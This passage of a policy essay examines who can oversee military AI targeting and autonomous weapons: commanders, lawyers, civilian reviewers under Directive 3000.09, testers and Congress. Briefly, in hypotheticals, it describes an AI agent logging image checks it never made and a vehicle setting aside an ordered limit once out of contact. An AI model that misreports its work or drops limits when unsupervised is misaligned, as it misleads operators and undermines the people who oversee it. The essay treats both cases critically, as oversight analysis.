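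Filler focuses on the earlier decision to use the system. The law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, so Filler concludes that nobody may use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. This argument applies well to a commander who fields an untested drone, but less well to the warehouse case, where the commander had test results and no reason to suspect they were out of date. The fault there seems to lie mainly with whoever installed the update without telling the unit.

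The professional standard covers more cases because it doesn't require a crime. Filler gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep when the crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. The captain still loses command for failing to build a crew that could act responsibly without supervision. Applied to AI, this standard gives commanders a strong motive to ask what has changed in the software since last week. But dismissing a commander doesn't fix the software, and if officers lose their careers whenever it behaves unexpectedly, they may start hiding those incidents.

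### Lawyers in the targeting cell

Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Military lawyers help write rules of engagement, check target lists and advise on particular strikes. Commanders can reject this advice, and they remain responsible for the attack even if they follow it.

When planners have days, a lawyer can ask for more intelligence. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes a case in which a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the lawyer has 30 of them to advise. A coalition partner's model has recommended the target with a confidence score of 0.94, based on intelligence that partner analysts the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, and according to the article, published Australian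 doctrine doesn't yet settle the question.

The article proposes a script of five questions for the lawyer:

- Is the target lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI?
- Is the expected civilian harm proportionate?
- Where did the data behind the recommendation come from?
- Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
- What would the lawyer ask with ten more seconds?

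Thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each question. Nobody can gather independent evidence that quickly, so the script helps only if someone gathered it earlier in the shift. If nobody did, the lawyer can at least say so, and the commander can refuse to authorise the strike.

The article also suggests requiring a second approver for strikes above a set level of risk and flagging any recommendation from a recently updated model. The flag would require fuller records and could lead to a later review, but it would not stop a strike. In the warehouse case, the commander would have learned about the update from the flag.

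Lawyers provide a partial check. They usually know the law better than the commander does, but they see the same information on the screen, and a lawyer who works in the commander's headquarters may find it awkward to object repeatedly. Political leaders can also dismiss both the lawyer and the commander.

### Command in place of control

Some researchers think the whole debate focuses on the wrong kind of human involvement. Many campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", and forty-two states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define it as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that an enemy can jam the link this supervision needs, and that constant supervision sacrifices the speed that armed forces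 want when they buy autonomous systems.

The proposed alternative, meaningful human command, comes from mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Under the proposal, a subordinate can be a machine, which can split its task and delegate the parts to other machines.

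Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional mission in which an unmanned ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery because enemy missiles rule out a helicopter. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for speed and concealment. The vehicle's orders are to put concealment ahead of speed and to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't arrive, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

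The paper treats this as a success, comparable to what a good human subordinate would do, and for an evacuation that seems right. But the system set the limit aside as soon as the commander was out of reach. A drone in the river valley that followed the same reasoning might lose contact at the 700-metre line, infer that the commander mainly wanted the tanks stopped, and cross it. An order to a weapon therefore needs to separate limits that the machine may relax to achieve the mission's purpose, such as arrival time, from limits that it may never cross. It also needs to specify what the machine does if the link fails. For example, the drones could turn back or keep searching inside the boundary until the window closes.

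The proposal is less convincing on accountability. Hepworth and colleagues want to secure it through team-based controls at the level of the whole military unit. But courts and promotion boards judge individuals, and even the commander in their story relied on people who had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle months earlier.

### Why commanders are the usual choice

Senior officers tend to describe oversight as the commander's job. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa on 19 May 2026 that whoever decides to use lethal violence must have "trust and confidence" that it will stay within the law of armed conflict. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) quotes him as adding that machines "can't be held accountable". Bradley called for a "reality check" on AI and promised that there would always be a human in the loop when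 his forces deliver violence. In *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*, White and Schogol (2026) report that he insisted the command doesn't let computers order or carry out lethal action.

Yet Bradley could also imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "in the loop" includes a commander who sets the limits and launches the weapon. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is appropriate human judgment. This is the Pentagon directive's own standard, and it also allows that judgment to be made before launch.

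There are good reasons to give commanders the main role. They know what the operation is for, so they can judge whether stopping the tanks is worth a risk to truck drivers. Under unity of command, one person directs all the forces on a task, so the officer who restricts the drones can also move artillery to cover the gap. Commanders also have more to lose personally than an engineer or a legislator, and Huntington would have added their professional pride as another reason.

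Commanders' interest in success is a weaker objection than it first appears. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that commanders want to create lethal effects at scale but also to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrong targets. Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. A unit notices at once when a drone hits its own vehicles, but the destruction of a truck in enemy territory may never appear in a report. Commanders' caution about civilians therefore probably depends on whether anyone counts civilian deaths.

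Commanders' dependence on other people's information is harder to overcome. The commander in the valley got the error rate of one in 200 from testers, who may have got much of their data from the vendor. Suppose the true rate at night is one in 50. The drones then make an average of 0.2 mistaken attacks a night instead of 0.05, or one every five nights. But even at the tested rate, there is a 22 percent chance of at least one mistaken attack in five nights, so a single one is weak evidence that the true rate is higher. An office that collected reports from forty such units would expect eight mistakes a night instead of two, and would probably spot the problem within days. Commanders can report the mistakes they see, but few will see enough to detect the problem themselves.

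Commanders have even less control over updates. Just Security lists overseeing updates among their duties, along with training units and testing systems after deployment, and adds that commanders needn't know how to code, just as they needn't know the physics of a bullet. That is fair, but unlike a bullet, an AI system can change after the army accepts it. Commanders could oversee updates if they were notified of every change and could postpone it until after a mission or restore the previous version. Postponing or reversing an update is risky, though, because it may repair a dangerous fault, and these powers would be of little use if the model runs on a vendor's servers and no older copy is available.

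### One headquarters to promote and govern

Bradley's command both promotes AI and judges whether it is good enough to use. A month before he urged caution in Tampa, he told lawmakers that special operations forces were integrating AI and autonomy "at every level", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026). The command also tests its own AI tools before using them.

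The United States plans to build a much larger headquarters around the same combination. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those the army or navy uses to build and equip its forces. Each service will also set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

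A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. The team's chief executive is Owen West, on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for a nominee for commander to reach the president and 1 October 2027 for initial operation. A new combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, needs legislation. But if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

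The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It contains nothing on testing, legal limits or civilian harm. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a fielded solution.

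It isn't yet clear how much the command will govern autonomous systems as well as promote them. A Senate committee's defence bill, which predates Hegseth's announcement, would permit a similar command with special powers over testing and limited purchasing powers, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The bill-summary site PolicyRisk reports that its commander would be the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association adds that the command would develop doctrine, run joint training and employ its systems through other combatant commands.

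The best argument for combining these roles is that the command would learn faster. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that armed forces need a system built to adapt. A tester who works beside the drone crews may hear about a fault the day it appears, while a separate agency may hear about it months later. The command would also build expertise that an ordinary brigade lacks.

Suppose a command's testers find that a new drone mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, and that a fix will take four months. The delay counts against the command's own measure of success. If the command fields the drone anyway, the mistaken strikes happen later in another commander's region. That commander is held responsible for them, while the headquarters that approved the drone faces few of the consequences.

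Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, which once held custody of American nuclear weapons, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics concluded that it favored promotion over regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency.

The Autonomous Warfare Command could keep its testers near the front while an office outside it makes the final judgment on their results. That office would need the raw test data, reports of mistakes from every region, and the power to suspend a system everywhere. The Senate bill would also require a department-wide review process for autonomous weapons and AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Its reviewers would need the same access to data and reports. Regional commanders should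 also be free to refuse a system the new command offers, since they will have to answer for the strikes.

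## What civilian defence officials can oversee

Civilian defence officials would be the most natural people to judge an autonomous weapon from outside the command that wants it. They are the political appointees and civil servants who run the defence department under the head of government. They decide what the department buys, whether units may have it, and whether a changed version needs new tests. In the United States, they oversee autonomous weapons mainly through the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

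### Which weapons need a senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Suppose the army wants to buy the drones from the river valley, which search an area for armoured vehicles and attack them. The brigade commander gave the drones only an area and some types of vehicle, so the directive would class them as autonomous.

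The army then has to check the exemptions. These weapons don't need a senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, and that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- similar supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
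- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a radio beam that stalls an engine

An operator can recall the drones, but hunting tanks in a valley isn't local defence, so they need the review.

The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles has very little time. But it probably covers the Patriot batteries that killed three airmen in 2003, so an exempt weapon can still be dangerous. Exempt weapons go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the department is supposed to document why each one is exempt before development and again before fielding.

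The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to stretch because it depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon can do. Tan points out that some weapons the armed forces field as semi-autonomous are capable of full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The directive requires regional commanders to get a new approval before using or modifying a weapon beyond its exemption. But the service that wants a weapon makes the initial judgment about whether to submit it. A working group from the policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise on this only if the service asks.

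### Who signs, and on what evidence

Before formal development, the drones would need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, they would need approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Each approval would therefore require two civilians and one military officer, any of whom could block the weapon. The directive lists what they must verify.

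| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Tests show how the weapon performs in realistic conditions |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use account for people and objects that aren't targets | Users have the training and doctrine to understand the weapon's limitations |
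| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Results exist, and engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For weapons with AI, officials must also check consistency with the department's ethical principles.

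Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The senior review partly addresses the second point, since three named officials must decide whether a particular design allows enough judgment. The objection still applies to the many weapons that never reach them.

Quick reprogramming lets engineers correct faults, but it also makes an approved weapon easy to change. A variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. If the vendor retuned the drones to mistake fewer trucks for armoured vehicles, the army could reasonably call this a repair, although the same change might make the drones worse at recognising buses. The directive requires tests of any change made after the initial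 operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work, but the three officials would learn the result only if somebody judged the change substantial.

Any official who takes part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver doesn't cancel the separate requirements for testing and legal review. However, the directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A law passed for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about waivers. An expiry date would also help, because a weapon issued in an emergency may otherwise stay in service for years without the waived review.

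### How often officials have used the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The department later became less open, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, a senior department expert told the outlet, "We have started that process," but gave no details because they were classified. A spokesperson then twice declined to discuss any particular weapon. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

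The early lack of reviews has several possible explanations. There may have been little to review, or services may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called the process incredibly rigorous, which could have deterred programme managers. Lawfare described a widespread belief, even inside the department, that the directive banned certain weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed to reporters that it doesn't, and added that it doesn't apply to early science and technology work (Breaking Defense, 2023).

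Secrecy about a particular drone is understandable, because disclosing details could show an enemy what the drone can do. Publishing how many weapons officials reviewed, rejected, sent back for changes or exempted by waiver would reveal much less. Without these figures, the public cannot tell whether officials review weapons rigorously or approve everything.

### Software that arrives by other routes

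The warehouse software would probably never have reached the three officials, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Even if the department treated the software as part of a weapon, it would still be exempt, because software that finds and ranks targets for an operator counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator makes the selection. Oliverio reported that critics at the September 2026 hearing in Congress also warned that the problem wasn't limited to weapons that select and engage targets.

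CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would match how the strikes happen, since an operator with 20 seconds per target contributes less to the result than the software does. But it could overwhelm the reviewers. If the department had fifty targeting tools and each changed every two weeks, there would be 1,300 updates a year, or about five every working day, and three of the busiest people in the Pentagon could not examine them properly. Officials could instead do a single review of each tool whose output can put a person or building on a strike list, and decide in advance which changes would require another review.

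Custom software now mostly goes through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a 2020 procedure that lets programmes plan briefly and then release software in frequent small steps. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether the pathway gives a programme office enough guidance on buying AI. They invented two programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, and followed both through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. At each step they rated the AI-specific guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

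The pathway covers cybersecurity and modular software development well. It gives weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it, or detecting a drop in its performance. It covers human oversight only partially, because the controls are scattered across supplementary documents instead of being built into the steps that programme offices must complete. Lugo and Davis list twenty documents that an office may need to consult, only five of them specific to AI. They conclude that offices rely on their own inconsistent interpretations, and they recommend adding a sub-path for AI to the existing procedure.

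The study covers guidance, not how offices behave, so a conscientious office may do much better than the documents require. But the guidance is weak on the points that mattered in the warehouse case. An office could have completed every planning step without deciding who had to approve a change in how the software scored buildings.

Such changes may also become more frequent. New Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development, "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The department's chief information officer signed the guidance but has no part in the senior review under the directive.

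The department can acquire general-purpose models even faster, because they already exist and it only has to buy access. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes systems such as Claude and ChatGPT as able to analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. An office might buy a model to summarise reports, and a targeting cell might later connect it to drone footage. The officials who approved the purchase would then have approved a use they had never considered, unless their approval was for a stated purpose and the new connection required a separate approval.

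### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. The update is meant to keep pace with the technology and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The order contains no instructions on the senior review, so the department could tighten that review, loosen it or leave it unchanged.

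In July, Tan described the update, due by 3 September, as still pending. As of early December, no new version seems to be public, and there is no confirmation that the department has finished one. The 2023 text is the latest available, so any account of what the rewrite changed would be guesswork.

The department's public comments don't make clear how it will revise the directive. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require this, so the statement makes sense only if the loop includes whoever activated the weapon. Repeating the phrase in the new version would change nothing, whereas requiring an operator to approve each target would make the rule much stricter.

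Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the department might move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. His trust is probably justified for faults that endanger American troops or waste missiles, but less so for faults that harm only people in enemy territory.

There is a good case for yearly review. Until now the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years, according to Horowitz. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. But a weapon can take several years to develop, so it might pass the development review under one set of rules and reach the fielding review under another. A department in a hurry could also use each yearly review to relax whichever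 rules had caused delay. Publishing each version with reasons for the changes would make that easier to notice.

Other parts of the memorandum affect software more directly. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures accordingly. It also calls for a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover targeting software that the directive leaves out. Another clause is meant to stop vendors from materially modifying a model without the government's knowledge and approval. In the warehouse case, this clause would have required the firm to tell someone in government about the update, but not necessarily someone who could test it.

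### Why testing belongs with civilian officials

Operators and commanders are not well placed to check the vendor's claims, so somebody else has to. Suppose that, after the Minab strike, a headquarters assigned an AI agent to compare every old target with a recent image. If the agent recorded a comparison it had never made, the operator would see a date on the screen wrongly indicating that the target had been checked.

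A headquarters trying out a model could easily miss that it sometimes invents results. If a model invents a result in 8 percent of runs and the staff give it 20 trial tasks, there is a 19 percent chance that it invents nothing during the trial. Even if it does invent a result, the staff may not notice. A central office can run thousands of trials, compare models from different vendors, and repeat the same tests after each update. It can also hire specialists whom a brigade would struggle to recruit.

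The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is suited to much of this work. Operational tests examine whether a system works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. Under the directive, the office sets standards for these tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and others on its oversight list, and judges whether systems on the list have met the standards. It also sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The services generally run the tests themselves, so the office's independence rests largely on its power to reject a weak plan and write its own assessment of the results.

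DOT&E's reports also go to the defence secretary and Congress, not only to the officials who run the programmes. In fiscal 2009, it prepared 14 such reports and oversaw 322 programmes, including 44 large information systems. Smaller programmes could also come under its oversight, because the criteria it published at the time included strong interest from Congress or the secretary's staff. If similar criteria still apply, officials could add targeting software without waiting for a new definition of a weapon.

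However, the office has no vote in the senior review. It has a seat on the working group that advises the three officials, and it has lost staff since 2025. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the office. The memorandum makes the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence responsible for standard methods for testing national security AI. Those agencies know a lot about securing software, but a targeting tool also needs to be tested for whether a tired operator can use it without hitting a school.

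The office could also help with the 1,300 updates. Suppose each new version of the warehouse software had to score the same 2,000 buildings, whose correct answers testers already knew. If the old version listed 2 percent of the civilian buildings as ammunition stores and the new one listed 3 percent, the office could hold the update and send it to the officials. The officials would only have to choose the level of error that triggers a new review, a political decision they could make in an afternoon.

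### Officials who review their own programmes

Civilian officials pass the legitimacy test more easily than anyone else in the department, because the president appoints and can dismiss the under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. They also have better access to knowledge than most overseers, because they can call on testers, lawyers and engineers. Whether they use that access depends on the information they receive. An under secretary who reads only a ten-page summary from the service that wants the drone has to trust that service's account.

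Civilian defence officials have enough time to approve a weapon but far too little to approve each strike. Their approvals also become outdated. The version they tested in the spring was no longer in use by the time of the warehouse strike, so they need continuing data from the field as well as a good initial review.

Independence is the hardest test for civilian defence officials to meet. The under secretaries for research and for acquisition sign reviews of weapons that their own offices help to develop and buy. The third civilian, responsible for policy, is further removed from that work but reports to the same secretary, Pete Hegseth. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes how in July he created the post of manager for unmanned weapons, who reports directly to him. The leaders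 of the project to build the Autonomous Warfare Command also report directly to him, according to Vincent. If an under secretary refused to approve a drone, the programme's managers could complain directly to the secretary.

The push for speed is partly justified. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Troops under drone attack have good reason to want those weapons quickly, and a slow review can also lead to deaths. Hiring more testers would be a safer way to shorten the wait than asking for less evidence.

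Officials have ample legal power to enforce their decisions, since they can refuse approval, withhold a purchase or order a system out of service. Nobody outside the government knows whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. Giving the test office a veto would make refusals more likely, but it would also let experts decide how much risk the country should accept, which is a choice for officials who answer to voters. A better rule would require officials who overrule the test office to give their reasons in a signed document and send a copy to someone outside the department.

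## What legislatures can oversee

A legislature is the obvious place to send the signed reasons of officials who overrule their testers, because voters elect its members directly and the defence secretary can neither promote nor dismiss them. But legislators are further from the battlefield than anyone in the chain of command, and no parliament could review each strike beforehand. Legislators can do useful work before strikes by setting rules and granting money, and afterwards by investigating what happened.

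### Laws, money and questions

A statute is the strongest tool because it binds every official and outlasts the people in office. The defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 whenever the president asks, but only Congress can change a statute, normally with the president's signature.

Congress can use its control of funding to influence details. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would withhold some funds until the department reports on its software acquisition pathway and revises how it runs the pathway, whose guidance on AI has many gaps. The bill would also restrict the travel budget of the under secretary for research and engineering, who signs the first senior review of an autonomous weapon. Restricting a travel budget is a mild punishment, but a committee is more likely to impose it than to cancel a weapon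 that troops need.

Committees can also require reports, question officials in public or closed hearings, and subpoena witnesses and documents. The Senate confirms under secretaries and the most senior commanders, including whoever leads the planned autonomous warfare command. Before the vote, senators can extract promises from a nominee, such as a commitment to share raw test data. They have much less leverage afterwards, and almost none over acting officials who serve without confirmation.

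The remaining tool is audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), headed by the Comptroller General, investigates federal programmes for Congress, and other laws require yearly audits of the Pentagon's accounts. But a department can easily survive bad findings. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its ninth financial audit, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), and senators proposed one of its largest budgets ever in the same month. Their bill would also repeal a requirement for the GAO to review missile-defence purchases, although missile defence relies on automatic engagement more than almost any other part of the armed forces.

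### Where the president's command begins

The US Constitution divides military authority between Congress and the president but does not clearly define where each one's authority ends. Article I lets Congress declare war, raise armies, fund them for up to two years at a time, and make rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Article II makes the president commander in chief.

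Courts have sided with Congress when a president's orders conflicted with a statute. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships sailing from those ports too. Captain George Little seized one, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held him liable for damages even though he was following orders. In 1952 the court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

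In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with the command of the forces and "the conduct of campaigns", and later administrations have relied on that idea to resist limits on how they fight. In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, David Barron and Martin Lederman (2008) searched two centuries of practice and found surprisingly little support for a presidential power over campaigns that Congress cannot regulate. Their history is persuasive, but it doesn't define the boundary between regulation by Congress and command by the president.

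A law that requires all military targeting software to keep logs is clearly a rule for the armed forces, while a law that forbids drones from attacking in one valley this week is clearly an attempt to command them. A requirement that a person approve every strike is harder to classify, because it is as general as the logging rule but could decide a battle. Congress can avoid most of this dispute by regulating purchases, since even a president who thinks Congress cannot dictate tactics needs congressional funding to buy drones.

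Congress also cannot easily give itself a right to approve particular weapons. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Under that ruling, a law could not make a waiver of the senior review depend on a committee's consent. Congress can require notice of the waiver, but to block it, both houses must pass a new law and either get the president's signature or override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

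### Patrols, alarms and secrecy

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarms" to "police patrols", terms they introduced and Feaver later applied to the armed forces. Political scientists had previously treated it as neglect that Congress inspects so little of what it could. Patrols, or routine inspections, use up legislators' time, mostly turn up conduct that nobody objects to, and miss whatever the inspectors don't sample. To set up fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information, hearings and the courts, so that they can spot violations and complain. Legislators then spend their time on problems that voters care about, and can take credit for fixing them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that alarms often produce better oversight too.

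The argument depends on who can see the damage and whom legislators listen to. When an agency pays pensions late, pensioners notice and write to their representative. Survivors of the warehouse strike know nothing about the vendor's update, and they cannot vote in the country that fired the missile. The people who know about the update work for the armed forces or the vendor and may face prosecution or a lawsuit for talking about it.

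Secrecy can also delay oversight of an incident that is already public. The deaths at the school in Minab were known within hours, but eight months later the Pentagon was still withholding the findings that might explain them.

Congress can make reporting problems more effective by protecting the people who report them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would order the Comptroller General to assess the department's use of nondisclosure agreements and study its protections for whistleblowers. The bill would also change those protections, which the study alone would not do. An operator who notices that software has started to label schools as barracks needs a lawful way to tell a committee and share the classified evidence.

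Patrols also take less work with AI than they did in 1984. If the system logs every approval of a target, auditors can estimate how often operators approve one in under five seconds. A random sample of 1,000 records gives the answer to within about three percentage points, whether the armed forces made 50,000 approvals that year or five million. The sample would probably miss a single unlawful strike, but it would show if the armed forces had stopped checking targets, a pattern a legislature can act on. The GAO could draw the sample if the law gave it access to the logs.

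### What US law already requires

Outside nuclear weapons, enacted US law on autonomous weapons mostly requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must give notice of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. This covers the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026, so the defence committees should learn what changed even if the public doesn't. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

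Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, added the rule on waivers. It requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver under the directive within 30 days of issuing it (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports.

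Section 1061 requires officials to state how long a waiver will last, which the directive doesn't. When that period ends, a committee can ask why the weapon is still in use without a review. But the 30-day deadline for notifying Congress starts when the secretary issues the waiver, so units may have used the weapon for a month before anyone in Congress hears of it. The rule also doesn't cover weapons that officials treat as exempt, because those need no waiver. Congress therefore gets no notice under section 1061 about a drone that a service classifies as semi-autonomous, or about the warehouse software.

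The fiscal 2026 act contains much more on AI, mostly in the part on cyber and related matters, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. These provisions deal largely with security, procurement and organisation. One, for example, requires the department to set up a team from several offices to assess AI models. None of the reporting rules specifies how much judgment a human must exercise before a strike, so the directive still governs that.

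### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the senior review into law. PolicyRisk reports that the bill's requirements would apply before prototyping, formal development or fielding. They would therefore start earlier than the directive's, which first requires a review before formal development.

The table is based on the Arms Control Association's description of the provisions. The last column is a judgment about the warehouse strike, assuming the law covers the software.

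| Provision | What it would require | Likely effect on the warehouse strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels" of it, and commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force | Little, since an operator did approve the strike |
| Means to stop | Operators can supervise a system, intervene, end its action and fall back on manual control | Little, since nobody saw a reason to stop |
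| Monitoring | The people in control get adequate data on the system | Some, if the data showed that the scoring had changed |
| Records | The system keeps the data and logic behind target selection | None beforehand, but investigators could trace the score to the update |
| Testing | The operational test office ensures that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | A lot, if the rule covers updates |
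| Incident repository | The department collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A lot, if other units had reported similar errors |
| Nuclear launch | AI takes no part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | None |

The provisions on tests, records and incidents are the most promising for that strike. Neither the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" nor the directive divides the duties between commanders and operators.

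It is unclear whether the act would cover such software. The committee's summary refers to a review process for "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which seems to include tools that only rank targets. PolicyRisk's summary refers more narrowly to autonomy and AI in weapons. Which summary is accurate determines whether the act would cover most of the AI that armed forces now use to choose targets.

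The test office is another weak point because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds in the same year the bill would give it this work, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress assigns the work without funding it, the office may have little choice but to approve other people's tests from the paperwork alone.

The bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI technologies, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". It also requires an assessment of whether personnel who rely on AI lose essential skills, and puts a senior official in charge of the matter. Senators who want more autonomous weapons also have good reason to want records of when those weapons fail.

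### The rival bills

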